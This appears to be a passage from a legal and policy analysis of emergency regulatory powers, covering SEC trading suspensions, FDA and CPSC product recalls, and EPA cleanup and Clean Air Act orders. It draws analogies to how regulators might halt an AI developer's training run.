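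The rest of the Act supported him. Under section 12(j), the SEC can suspend a security's registration for up to 12 months, which also stops brokers from trading it, but only after notice and a hearing. According to the Supreme Court transcript for the second day of argument, Sloan pointed out that the SEC had stopped trading for 370 days without a hearing, longer than section 12(j) would have allowed after one. Rehnquist concluded that Congress meant the ten days to give the SEC time to prepare a slower remedy.

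The SEC also relied on its history of issuing consecutive orders since 1944 and on a Senate committee's express acceptance of the practice in 1963. Rehnquist was not persuaded that a few lines in a committee report showed what Congress as a whole knew or wanted. A 1975 Senate report was evidence against the SEC's position, since it indicated that the SEC was expected to use section 12(j) in long cases.

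The SEC's best argument was that an injunction requires evidence and binds only the manipulators, so everyone else can go on buying at a false price. Pitt said that without further suspensions the SEC would have to let a manipulation continue while it found out who was responsible. Rehnquist replied that the SEC could publish what it knew after ten days and let investors judge for themselves.

Publishing the facts counters a false press release better than it counters ongoing price manipulation, because investors who know about the manipulation still cannot tell what the shares are worth. But the SEC had sued Canadian Javelin and some of its principals just as the first series of suspensions began, which weakened its claim that it needed more time. Rehnquist added that if ten days were too few, the SEC should ask Congress for more.

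### Brennan and Blackmun

All nine justices ruled against the SEC, but three did not join Rehnquist's opinion. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought it too gentle on the agency. The SEC had kept one security suspended for 13 years. Pitt explained that court-appointed officers in a bankruptcy had asked for that suspension, and that the SEC would not do the same again. Almost every Canadian Javelin notice used the same stock phrase about the public interest and gave no reasons. When the SEC finally let Sloan apply for a hearing, he had to explain under oath why its conclusions were wrong, although it had not told him what they were.

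Brennan wanted the SEC to state its reasons for each order. He feared that the ruling would otherwise have no force, because an outsider could not tell whether a second order rested on new facts or old ones.

Justice Harry Blackmun thought Congress had accepted some consecutive suspension orders in 1964, and he would have allowed them in a real emergency, for instance if the SEC could not warn the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days. He also noted that section 12(j) did not help when someone other than the company had broken the law. But he found a year of suspensions with hardly any explanation indefensible.

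Blackmun's approach suits a complicated investigation better, but it would be hard to enforce. A judge would have to decide whether each renewal responded to a real emergency, usually after the renewal had expired. Under Rehnquist's rule, a judge only has to decide whether the circumstances have changed.

### When new facts appear

The Court did not decide whether the SEC may issue a second order when it discovers something new, although Rehnquist assumed for the sake of argument that it could. The SEC claimed three grounds for the second series: manipulation, a change of management and a late annual report. Rehnquist doubted that the change of management was a separate ground, and noted that even three grounds would leave 34 of the 37 orders unexplained. By Sloan's count, the SEC had issued 32 of them before the management changed or the report was late.

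Suppose the SEC suspends trading in a mining company's shares over a false claim that it has found gold. On the ninth day, investigators learn that a broker has been trading the shares with himself to raise the price. If the broker acted alone, his trades are a new scheme, so a second suspension is probably lawful. If he and the company planned everything together, the trades are more evidence of the same scheme, and the SEC probably has to let trading resume after the tenth day.

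A training run would raise this problem repeatedly, because officials could test each new checkpoint. If a model scored slightly higher on a test of dangerous skills than it had ten days earlier, the higher score might be a new fact or just more evidence of the original danger. One of the House bills on AI would bar successive provisional orders, so this distinction could determine how long a run stays stopped.

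For long cases, the SEC must go to court or use section 12(j), which also lets it revoke a security's registration permanently. Section 12(j) applies only if the company itself broke the Act or the SEC's rules, so the gap that Pitt and Blackmun described remains. When Congress rewrote section 12(k) in 1990, it changed the limit from ten days to ten business days and added the emergency power that the SEC used in 2008, but it still did not let the SEC extend the suspension of a single security.

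### How a ten-day order can last for years

Many small companies' shares trade over the counter, through dealers who quote prices, rather than on an exchange. SEC Rule 15c2-11 generally requires a dealer to check current information about a company before publishing a quote. Under the "piggyback" exception, dealers can skip this check if the shares already have regular quotes. A suspension interrupts the quotes, so the exception can lapse. The shares then return to normal trading only if a dealer files the paperwork (Form 211, according to Hamilton & Associates' *SEC Trading Suspensions Under the Securities Exchange Act*). Dealers have little reason to do this for a company whose shares the SEC has just suspended from trading.

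The SEC suspended trading in the shares of Nano Magic, a maker of cleaning products with about 20 employees, from 1 to 14 May 2020. This was one of more than 20 suspensions over COVID-19 claims early in the pandemic. The notice, SEC (2020), was more informative than those Brennan had criticised, because it cited questions about the accuracy of information in the market. People online were claiming that Nano Magic had patented a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus. In the weeks before the suspension, its average closing share price had risen 218%.

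A suspended company can ask the SEC to end the order under Rule 550 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)*. Anyone the suspension harms can file a sworn petition with specific facts showing that it is unnecessary. The SEC can hold a hearing, ask for more documents or decide on the information it already has, and the rule sets no deadline. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the judges may consider only the information the SEC had when it issued the order. They cannot grant a stay without first holding a hearing and finding the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

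Nano Magic filed its petition on 6 May 2020, while the suspension was in force, and asked for a quick decision. It said strangers had posted the false claims. The SEC's enforcement staff replied that false information can mislead investors whoever posts it. That was a fair reason to pause trading, but the SEC did not have to find that Nano Magic had done anything wrong to rely on it.

The SEC took more than four years to decide Nano Magic's challenge to its trading suspension (Metry, 2025, *Initial Decision on Equal Access to Justice Act Application*). In June 2022 a federal appeals court declined to order a decision, partly because the SEC said it expected to issue one in the coming months. Earlier that year, the SEC had disclosed that it suspended trading partly because of information that a Nano Magic director had sold shares at a profit. The company replied that the seller was the director's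 brother, who had no seat on the board. The staff said the sales did not matter to the suspension, but an early hearing could have established within days who sold the shares.

Nano Magic needed nearly three years to find a dealer willing to file the form. In October 2024 the SEC cancelled the suspension retroactively, without giving reasons. The company's law firm, Dickinson Wright, says nobody had got a suspension set aside before.

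Nano Magic then asked the SEC to pay its legal fees, as Air Trek had successfully asked the FAA to do. Dean Metry, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, refused in July 2025 because the Equal Access to Justice Act covers agency cases only if the law requires a formal hearing, and no law requires one for a Rule 550 petition. Metry nevertheless said the case raised "serious questions" about how the agency obtains suspensions (Corso, *SEC Escapes Atty Fee Bid After Rare In-House Loss*, 2025). The commissioners agreed that September to review his decision (SEC, *Order Granting Petition for Review and Scheduling Briefs*, 2025).

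An expiry date fully protects a business only if the business can restart without anyone else's help. A developer that owns its chips could resume a training run from a checkpoint the day an order lapsed, but one that rents them would need its cloud provider to agree.

Companies listed on a stock exchange do not need a dealer to file Form 211, but the exchange can impose its own halt. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the SEC suspended trading in 14 exchange-listed companies based in Asia over suspected manipulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). In nearly every case, the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq then halted trading with no end date. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, thought the timing suggested that the exchanges and the SEC were coordinating. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment.

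In February 2026 Nasdaq sought a further power, proposing a rule that would let it delist a company after an SEC suspension if it judged this to be in the public interest (FindKnowDo, *SEC Extends Review of Nasdaq Delisting Proposal*, 2026). *Sloan* stops the SEC from renewing its order on the same facts, but the ruling did not address what an exchange may do after the ten days. A company can therefore lose its place on the exchange because of trading by strangers, without the SEC having to prove its suspicions at a hearing.

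## Product recalls: mandatory powers and negotiated withdrawals

The SEC can halt trading in a company's shares without first asking the company to act, but the main recall laws are slower. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must invite a food company to withdraw a product before ordering the company to stop selling it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers household goods such as toys and treadmills, must normally offer a formal hearing before issuing an order. Companies carry out almost all recalls voluntarily, though some do so only because they expect an order.

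### What has to happen before an order

Until 2011 the FDA generally had to persuade a food company to recall a contaminated product or go to court. Congress then gave it a recall power, now section 350l of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, which has four steps:

1. The FDA finds a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated, otherwise unsafe or missing an allergen warning, and that it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. It invites the company to stop distributing the food and recall it.
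2. If the company refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell its suppliers and customers to do the same.
3. The company can have an informal hearing within two days of that order.
4. If the FDA still thinks the food must leave the market, it amends the order to require a recall. If the grounds prove inadequate, it must withdraw the order.

Only the second step, the order to stop shipping, takes effect immediately. If the FDA turns out to be wrong, a company that has stopped shipping can start again, but it cannot easily undo a recall after customers have thrown the food away. That is a good reason to hold the hearing after the stop order and before any recall order. Only the FDA Commissioner can order the recall. However, the law sets no deadline for a decision after the hearing and no limit on how long the stop order can last.

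Section 360h(e) of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1990, lets the FDA order a company to stop distributing a medical device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA doesn't have to invite the company to act voluntarily first, but it must find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. A hearing follows within 10 days, and only then can the FDA require a recall.

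The company still gets some warning. *21 C.F.R. Part 810—Medical Device Recall Authority* (1996) requires the FDA to give it a chance to consult before the order. *Device Cease Distribution/Notification Order Procedures Allow for 11th-Hour Negotiations* (The Gray Sheet) described this as an opportunity to talk the agency out of acting. After the order, the company can ask for a written review, and the regulation gives the FDA 15 working days to answer. But the answer comes from the official who issued the order, whereas a grounded charter company can appeal to a separate agency.

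A device recall cannot require patients to hand over their devices, since removing a faulty pacemaker, for example, may be more dangerous than leaving it in. The FDA also cannot recall a device from a hospital if removing it would create a greater health risk than leaving it there. Reactors raise the same concern, because a badly drafted order to stop one could cause an accident.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to stop selling a product that presents a "substantial product hazard", warn buyers, and repair, replace or refund it. The CPSC must first offer the company a formal hearing with witnesses. If a product poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury, the CPSC can sue in federal court, where a judge can order a recall or let officials seize the goods. Once it has sued, the CPSC can also issue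 its own orders without a hearing.

| Product | Before any order | What can take effect before a hearing | When the hearing takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | The FDA invites the company to recall | An order to stop distribution and notify others | Within 2 days of the stop order |
| Medical devices | The company can consult the FDA | An order to stop distribution and tell doctors and hospitals to stop using the device | Within 10 days of the stop order |
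| Household goods | The CPSC usually negotiates | Nothing, unless the CPSC has sued over an imminent hazard | Before the order |

Congress has since given the FDA a similar power over cosmetics, and the agency must again first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. Under the U.S. Code, the hearing held within 10 days of a cosmetics order must consider whether "adequate evidence" justifies the order. The NRC uses the same phrase for its immediately effective orders.

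### Three days to the first food recall order

The FDA issued its first mandatory food recall order in 2018, seven years after Congress created the power. The order went to Triangle Pharmanaturals, a year-old company in Las Vegas that sold capsules and powder made from kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that some people take for pain. According to the agency's press release (FDA, 2018), two samples collected by Oregon officials and four collected by the FDA tested positive for salmonella. Triangle refused to show investigators its records, and its employees would not discuss the test results.

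On Friday 30 March, the FDA invited Triangle to recall the products and gave it 24 hours. On Saturday it ordered the company to stop distribution. Triangle did not ask for a hearing in time, so the FDA issued its *Amended Order* (2018) at 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time on Monday. It gave Triangle 24 hours to notify its customers and publish a press release, and five days from the start of the recall to supply sales records. It also required weekly progress reports.

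All this happened over the Easter weekend, when a small company might struggle to find a lawyer. Pilots have made a similar complaint about FAA orders that arrive during the holidays. But Triangle had a weaker case than most for more time. The FDA had publicly named it as a distributor of contaminated kratom on 23 March, according to The Rose Sheet's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018), and the FDA sent the recall order to two law firms as well as to the company.

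The order covered every product containing powdered kratom that Triangle handled, although only six samples had tested positive for salmonella. This was reasonable because Triangle had withheld records that might have shown which batches were safe. The FDA also wanted people to avoid all kratom, contaminated or not, so Triangle might have suspected that the order served that aim. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency was pursuing its wider concerns separately, and the order relied only on the salmonella.

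The FDA took three days to issue the order, but Triangle took much longer to obey it. On 20 April, the Council to Improve Foodborne Outbreak Response (CIFOR) posted an FDA message to state officials under the title *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018). The FDA wrote that Triangle had agreed to comply but had not begun the recall or supplied a full product list or its distribution records. It asked the states to tell shops to stop selling the products and to use their own powers against any shop that refused.

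A recall depends on many people besides the company that receives the order. In a letter to food industry leaders about failed recalls, the FDA said some shops had left recalled goods on the shelves, and a few had put returned items back on sale. Halting a training run would require far fewer people to cooperate, because the developer or its cloud provider can stop the computation. An order to withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download would be harder to enforce than the kratom recall, because each user can make more copies.

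### A case in which the threat was enough

Five years earlier, the FDA had used the first step of the same law against Kasel, a Denver company that made dog treats for retailers such as Target and Costco. In 2012 every finished treat that inspectors tested contained salmonella, as did 48 of 87 samples from around the factory, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013). Kasel recalled several lots but refused to recall everything it had made at the factory between April and September.

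Publicity alone did not change Kasel's mind. After another positive test in November, the company said it would wait for its own results, according to dvm360's *Dog treat manufacturer bends to will of FDA after Salmonella findings*. On 6 December the FDA warned the public not to feed dogs one of the products. Most of the treats had a two-year shelf life, so contaminated ones could stay in shops and homes for a long time.

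On 13 February 2013 the FDA sent Kasel a formal invitation to recall, with two business days to reply. Kasel announced the wider recall on 19 February, six days after the letter and 75 days after the public warning. *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (Food Safety News, 2013) reports that, according to an FDA spokesperson, the threat of an order triggered the recall.

The comparison is imperfect because the December warning concerned one product, while the February letter covered five months of production. Still, Kasel had resisted a wider recall for months and gave way within a week, which is good evidence that the threat mattered. USPlabs, the second company to receive such an invitation, also recalled its product without an order. *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (Kaur and Ellison, 2018) reports that the FDA sent that invitation in November 2013 over OxyElite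 Pro, a supplement it had linked to liver illness.

### Peloton and the power to warn

The CPSC could not threaten Peloton with a quick order over the Tread+, a treadmill that could pull a child, a pet or a ball under its rear end. Peloton reported the problem to the CPSC on 4 March 2021 and publicly disclosed a child's death two weeks later, but it did not agree to a recall.

On 17 April the CPSC told people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. It said it knew of 39 incidents, including the death. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, and said customers could keep using the machine if they followed the safety instructions. On 5 May Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills and offered full refunds. Its chief executive, John Foley, said the company had been wrong to resist. The recall notice listed 72 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine,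 29 of which involved injured children.

Talks continued during those 18 days, so the warning may not have been the only reason for the recall. It was probably the main reason, because the CPSC could not have finished a formal hearing for many months, while the warning could damage sales immediately.

Congress has made such warnings difficult to issue. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the CPSC must usually show a company the information 15 days before publicly naming the company. It must also consider the company's comments and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If it decides to publish over the company's objection, it must normally give another five days' notice, which gives the company time to ask a judge to block the release. The CPSC can shorten these periods if it finds that public health and safety require it. Stricter limits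 apply to disclosing what a company has reported about its own product.

Supporters of section 6(b) can cite cases like Nano Magic's, in which a small company spent years recovering from an official notice about claims that strangers had made. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to report defects. But when a warning arrives 20 days late, families keep using a dangerous machine, and a company that knows this can negotiate more slowly.

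The longest delay in Peloton's case came before the CPSC knew about the problem. The CPSC later said that Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 and had more than 150, about twice the number in the recall notice, by the time it told the agency over two years later. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for reporting late. A faster recall power would have shortened the delay by at most the two months between Peloton's report and the recall. An order to halt a training run would have the same limitation if only the developer had seen the dangerous test results.

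### Amazon's three and a half years

Amazon contested a case instead of settling it. The CPSC filed a complaint on 14 July 2021 over goods that other sellers had offered on Amazon's website and Amazon had stored and shipped. They included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound, children's sleepwear that could catch fire too easily, and almost 400,000 hair dryers without protection against electric shock in water.

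Amazon had already stopped selling most of the goods, told buyers about the danger and given them credits. It argued that it only provided logistics for the sellers and so was not legally responsible for a recall. The CPSC ruled in July 2024 that Amazon was a distributor and issued its final order in January 2025, three and a half years after the complaint. Amazon sued to overturn the order in March 2025.

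The delay was less dangerous than it sounds because Amazon had stopped most of the sales. The parties were mainly arguing about what Amazon owed people who already had the goods. For a product still on sale, a wait that long would make the threat of a hearing almost useless.

The CPSC's ability to decide such cases has since become less certain. President Trump removed three of its five commissioners in May 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office that July while they challenged their removal. A fourth commissioner left in August, leaving only Peter Feldman. The CPSC still has the same legal powers, but its statute normally requires at least two commissioners for a quorum. A company could therefore challenge a recall order issued by a single commissioner, whereas a voluntary recall does not need a ruling.

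### Why companies agree, and when they stall

A company that recalls a product voluntarily can choose much of the wording and timing, and it avoids an official finding that customers could use against it in court. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, staff generally make no preliminary finding of a hazard if the company is ready to start a recall within 20 working days of reporting the problem. A voluntary recall also lets the regulator get the product off the market without having to prove its case. A food company that defies an order faces civil penalties and may have to pay the FDA's costs, as Kaur and Ellison explain.

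Suppose a company earns $20,000 a day from a suspect product, and penalties and bad publicity would make a forced withdrawal cost it $400,000 more than a voluntary one. If the regulator needs 60 days to get a court order, the company earns $1.2 million by stalling and comes out $800,000 ahead. If the regulator can stop sales in three days, stalling earns only $60,000 and leaves the company $340,000 worse off. With these invented figures, the company should withdraw the product voluntarily right away if it expects an order within 20 days.

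A public warning can have the same effect by reducing sales. If the warning cuts earnings to $5,000 a day, stalling for 60 days brings in $300,000, less than the extra cost of a forced withdrawal. The CPSC had this kind of leverage over Peloton even without a quick order.

The same calculation may explain why the threat worked on Kasel but not on Triangle. Kasel supplied national chains and could have lost their business if it defied the FDA. Triangle was a new company selling a product that the FDA wanted people to avoid altogether, so it may have had little reputation to protect.

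Officials expected from the start that they would seldom need the food power, because the threat could be as effective as an order, according to The Rose Sheet. They have used it rarely. The FDA had sent only three formal invitations by April 2018, one of which led to an order. It did not use the power in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*, and its reports for 2021 and 2022 list no uses. Food recalls themselves are common, with 431 under the FDA's jurisdiction in 2024 and 523 in 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine.

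### Delay in voluntary recalls

Rare use of a mandatory recall power does not prove that the threat of it leads companies to recall products voluntarily. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all of them voluntary. The FDA has used its mandatory device recall power only four times since 1990, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfectant, and has not used it since 1992. FDA officials told GAO that the procedure takes a lot of time and staff. A manufacturer that knows this may doubt that the agency would order a recall.

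Two examples in the GAO report show how long persuasion can take. In November 2022 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that was selling unapproved diagnostic devices and asked it to remove them. The company did not start a recall until August 2023, after a more formal request. In the other case, inspectors found that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began in December. The FDA classed both products as moderate risks, so it probably could not have met the standard for a mandatory order, which requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

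Food recalls have been slow even when the danger was more serious. In December 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, examined 30 recalls from 2012 to 2015. On average, companies began them 57 days after the FDA learned of the hazard. A recall of nut butter contaminated with salmonella took 165 days to begin. The inspector general did not choose the recalls at random, so the average may not be typical. The FDA had its mandatory power throughout this period and could have sent the kind of letter that got Kasel to act in six days. The agency has since set up a team of senior officials to speed up difficult decisions.

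### What a private agreement leaves out

In a voluntary recall, the FDA can recommend changes to the company's plan but cannot require them. Officials told GAO about a manufacturer that did not want to alert the press, although the FDA thought the danger justified it. Another manufacturer wanted to rewrite a device's instructions, but the FDA wanted the device removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several conference calls. When talks fail, the FDA can publish its own warning, but doctors and patients may then receive conflicting accounts of the device.

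GAO recommended that the government consider whether the FDA needs the power to impose its changes to a company's recall plan. That power would fix some weak recalls, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for a company to recall a product voluntarily. A company that would have to follow the FDA's plan either way might prefer to wait for an order and the hearing that comes with it.

Private agreements also leave legal questions unanswered. If Amazon had settled in 2021, buyers might have received a recall notice years earlier, but the CPSC would not have ruled on whether a company that stores and ships other sellers' goods counts as a distributor. If the courts uphold that ruling, it will apply to every business that works the same way.

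The food law restores some of the lost openness by requiring an annual public report. The report must identify every food for which the FDA sent a formal invitation to recall or issued an order, and describe any recall order that was not backed by a test confirming contamination. As a result, anyone can read what inspectors found at Kasel's factory and when the company gave in, even though the FDA never issued an order. The law does not cover informal pressure before the first letter, and no federal law requires a similar report on the AI companies that voluntarily paused some of their work in 2026.

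## Environmental orders that cannot be challenged in court until enforced

A company that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) orders to clean up hazardous waste may wait years for a hearing, while a food company that the FDA orders to stop shipping can have one within two days. The Superfund law (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA) bars recipients from challenging an order in court before the government sues, a challenge known as pre-enforcement review. The Clean Water Act has no such bar. Under the Clean Air Act, an emergency order lapses after 60 days unless the government goes to court.

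### Obey or refuse

Section 106 of CERCLA lets EPA order a cleanup when it finds that there "may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment from an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance (GovInfo). EPA can send the order to the site's current owner, some former owners and companies that arranged for waste to go there. Liability is strict, so a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

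Before issuing an order for a long-term cleanup, EPA must publish its plan, take comments and answer the significant ones, as Judge David Tatel explained in *Gen. Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010). But a company cannot put its case to a neutral judge then. Once the order arrives, the company has two choices.

| | Obey | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next | The company does the cleanup and pays for it | EPA sues to enforce the order, or does the cleanup and sues for its costs |
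| When a judge hears the objection | After the work is finished, if EPA refuses to reimburse the company | When EPA sues, which may be years later |
| What the company risks | Losing the cost of the cleanup | The cost of the cleanup, daily fines and punitive damages of up to three times EPA's costs |

Section 113(h) makes these the only choices. With a few exceptions, it provides that "No Federal court shall have jurisdiction" to review a section 106 order (quoted by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in 2004). *Ninth Circuit Rejects CERCLA Citizen Suit Jurisdiction Over Pursuit of UAO Penalties*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, treats those words as a limit on the courts' power and not just a rule about timing. A judge therefore cannot make an exception for a company whose case looks strong.

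The fines apply to a company that wilfully disobeys an order "without sufficient cause". The statute sets a maximum of $25,000 a day, according to CustomsMobile's *Abatement actions*, and inflation adjustments had raised this to $37,500 by 2010. Fines can accumulate for up to six years before EPA sues, which at the 2010 maximum comes to about $82 million.

Suppose a cleanup would cost $10 million, and the company thinks it has a 40% chance of proving that it isn't liable. If it obeys, it spends $10 million and has a 40% chance of getting the money back, so its expected cost is $6 million. If it refuses, EPA does the work, and the company has a 60% chance of having to repay the $10 million, which also comes to $6 million. But if there is a one-in-three chance that a judge who rules against the company will add the maximum punitive damages of $30 million, refusing costs another $6 million on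 average. These figures are invented and leave out legal fees and daily fines, but any risk of a penalty makes refusing more expensive than obeying, whatever the company's chance of winning.

### General Electric's challenge

General Electric (GE) had received at least 68 of these orders by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled on the scheme in 2010. It was also taking part in cleanups at 79 active sites where EPA could issue more. One of those sites covered about 200 miles of the Hudson River, which two GE factories had helped pollute with industrial chemicals called PCBs.

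GE sued in 2000. Section 113(h) did not block the case because the company was challenging the statute itself, not a particular order. GE argued that the scheme denied due process because the penalties were so large that companies had to obey orders they believed were wrong, and because merely issuing an order hurt a company's share price, brand and credit before anyone had heard its side.

GE said that in 30 years EPA had issued 1,700 orders to more than 5,400 companies, requiring work that cost $5 billion (Vicini 2011, Reuters). That averages about $3 million and three companies per order. By these figures, EPA used the power routinely, issuing more than one order a week, although the statute describes it as a response to imminent danger. We cannot tell from them how many orders were mistaken. Companies may obey because they fear the penalties, or because they know they left the waste there.

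The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA. Tatel accepted that the cost of obeying and the threat of fines together could affect the company's property. But the company could refuse to obey and make EPA sue, which would give it a hearing before it lost anything. A court could then impose penalties only if the order was valid and the company had wilfully disobeyed without sufficient cause, and even then the court could choose not to.

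Tatel held that investors caused the fall in GE's share price by reacting to the order, so the Due Process Clause did not protect GE against that loss. By the same reasoning, a fall in valuation after an order would not entitle an AI developer to an earlier hearing. This part of the ruling is hard on a listed company, since a fall in its share price can cost its owners more than the cleanup, and EPA does not have to repay that loss if the order turns out to be wrong.

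The Seventh and Ninth Circuits had already upheld the scheme, according to the law firm Seyfarth. GE asked the Supreme Court to rule on both of its arguments, but the Court declined on 6 June 2011 (SCOTUSblog, *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*).

Refusing to obey a cleanup order is a workable way to get a hearing partly because EPA can do the cleanup itself and bill the recipient. Officials could not carry out an order to halt a training run themselves. If the developer refused, the run would continue until a judge issued an injunction, and it might finish before then.

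### When penalties keep a company out of court

GE based its coercion argument on *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision. Minnesota had cut the fares that railways could charge, and anyone who charged more risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. A railway could test the law by breaking it and contesting the prosecution, but few employees would risk prison to do so. Justice Rufus Peckham held that the state could not enforce penalties this severe because they had the same effect as forbidding the railway to go to court.

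The Court applied the idea to an agency's orders in *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920). To contest the prices a state commission had set, a laundry had to disobey them and risk penalties of $500 a day. Justice Louis Brandeis held that if the laundry had reasonable grounds for its challenge, the state could not collect penalties for the period of the lawsuit, even if the prices proved lawful.

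*Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994) limited this argument by refusing to let a mining company seek a court ruling before federal officials cited it for breaking a safety law. The Supreme Court reasoned that the fines could become onerous, but that the company would not have to pay them until a review commission and an appeals court had considered its objections.

Under these cases, Congress can make a company wait to challenge an order in court if the company can raise a reasonable objection without risking ruin. The words "sufficient cause" therefore mattered so much in GE's case. If they protect every company with a reasonable objection, the Superfund scheme gives about as much protection as Brandeis required. Its weakness is that a company must decide whether to obey years before a judge rules on whether its objection was reasonable.

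### Sackett and the missing sentence

In 2007 EPA sent an order under the Clean Water Act to Michael and Chantell Sackett, who were preparing to build a house on a lot of about two-thirds of an acre in Idaho. EPA had concluded that the lot contained protected wetlands and told the couple to remove the earth and rock they had put there. The Sacketts disagreed and asked for a hearing, but EPA refused. The government said they risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day, half for violating the Act and half for disobeying the order.

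The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012) that the Sacketts could challenge EPA's order in court immediately. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a final agency decision if they have no other adequate remedy in court, unless another statute rules that out. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the order was final because it imposed duties and EPA would not reconsider it. Waiting for EPA to sue was not an adequate remedy, because the couple could not start that case themselves and their possible fines grew every day.

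The government argued that Congress had meant EPA to act quickly and that early lawsuits would slow it down. Scalia replied that this was true of all agency action and could not overcome the general presumption that courts may review it. The Sacketts could sue when the recipient of a Superfund order cannot because the Clean Water Act has no sentence like section 113(h). The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would have required the same result, so *Sackett* left the ruling against GE in place.

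A lawsuit filed before enforcement can still take years, and it does not suspend the order unless a judge grants a stay. The Sacketts needed a second Supreme Court case to establish that the Clean Water Act did not cover their land, and they won it in 2023, more than 15 years after they received the order.

If Congress created an emergency power over AI and said nothing about lawsuits, *Sackett* would give a developer a strong argument that it could sue as soon as it received a final order. Congress would have to write any restriction on such suits into the law, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act bill have tried to do.

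### Objecting later instead of earlier

*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) dealt with the opposite situation, in which a party could have challenged an agency decision early but did not. McLaughlin, a medical practice, sued McKesson, a healthcare company, for faxing it unwanted advertising. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that the law on junk faxes did not cover faxes received through an online service. Under the Hobbs Act, only federal appeals courts can decide whether certain agency orders are valid, and challenges must be filed within 60 days. The trial judge therefore thought he had to accept the FCC's reading.

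The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that in an enforcement case, which here included McLaughlin's private lawsuit, the trial judge must decide what the law means and give the agency's view only appropriate respect. Congress can change that rule only by saying so expressly. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had already changed it in the Hobbs Act by giving the appeals courts exclusive power.

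Together, *McLaughlin* and *Sackett* make it harder for an agency to argue that a statute implicitly bars a company from challenging an order in court, either before or during enforcement. A law that expressly barred both kinds of challenge would be difficult to reconcile with due process. But *McLaughlin* concerned the meaning of a statute, not an agency's findings of fact, and the FCC had not ordered McKesson to stop doing anything. Courts have not settled how much the decision would help a company that ignored an emergency order and raised its objections later.

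### Sixty days at the Limetree Bay refinery

Superfund orders mostly require a company to clean up old waste. In May 2021 EPA used a different power, section 303 of the Clean Air Act, against the Limetree Bay oil refinery, which had been running that week. The refinery is on St. Croix, an island of about 50,000 people in the U.S. Virgin Islands. It had closed in 2012, and new owners resumed production in February 2021.

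Four incidents followed in just over three months, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021):

- On 4 February the refinery's flare, a 230-foot tower that burns off waste gas, sprayed an oily mist over a nearby neighbourhood. Many residents drink rainwater from household tanks, and 70 of the first 135 tanks with test results were contaminated.
- In late April the gas entering the flare contained up to 565 times the permitted concentration of hydrogen sulfide, which is toxic. Three schools closed because of the smell.
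- From 5 to 7 May strong fumes closed schools again, and the governor called out the National Guard.
- On 12 May there was a fire at the flare, and oil fell on homes and roads. An EPA employee found some on a windshield.

Section 303 has a stricter trigger than the Superfund law, because EPA must have evidence that a pollution source "is presenting" an imminent and substantial endangerment, not just that there may be one. EPA can issue an order only if a lawsuit would be too slow to protect the public. Before issuing one, it must also consult local authorities and try to confirm its information. In this case, EPA consulted the islands' environmental department, and an expert contractor concluded that the incidents met the endangerment test.

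The order of 14 May took effect as soon as EPA issued it. A regional division director signed it, whereas only the head of the FDA can order a food recall. The order required the company to stop all refining and hire independent auditors whom EPA approved. The auditors could not have worked for the company in the previous three years. They had to send their report to EPA and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes to a draft. By day 56, the company had to submit a plan for fixing the problems the auditors found.

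Limetree had already shut down its processing units the day before. The order still mattered because Limetree had also paused the refinery in early April, and the hydrogen sulfide incident followed soon after it restarted. Under the order, the company could not decide on its own that the plant was safe to reopen.

Limetree protested that EPA had no legal authority to issue the order, and it was unclear whether the company would comply, according to St. Croix Source's *Limetree Protests EPA Shutdown, Calls Order Unlawful*. Disobeying the order could have cost Limetree $48,762 a day for each violation. The refinery could process 200,000 barrels a day, so one such fine would come to about 24 cents a barrel at full capacity. EPA's power to seek an injunction or criminal penalties was therefore probably the greater threat.

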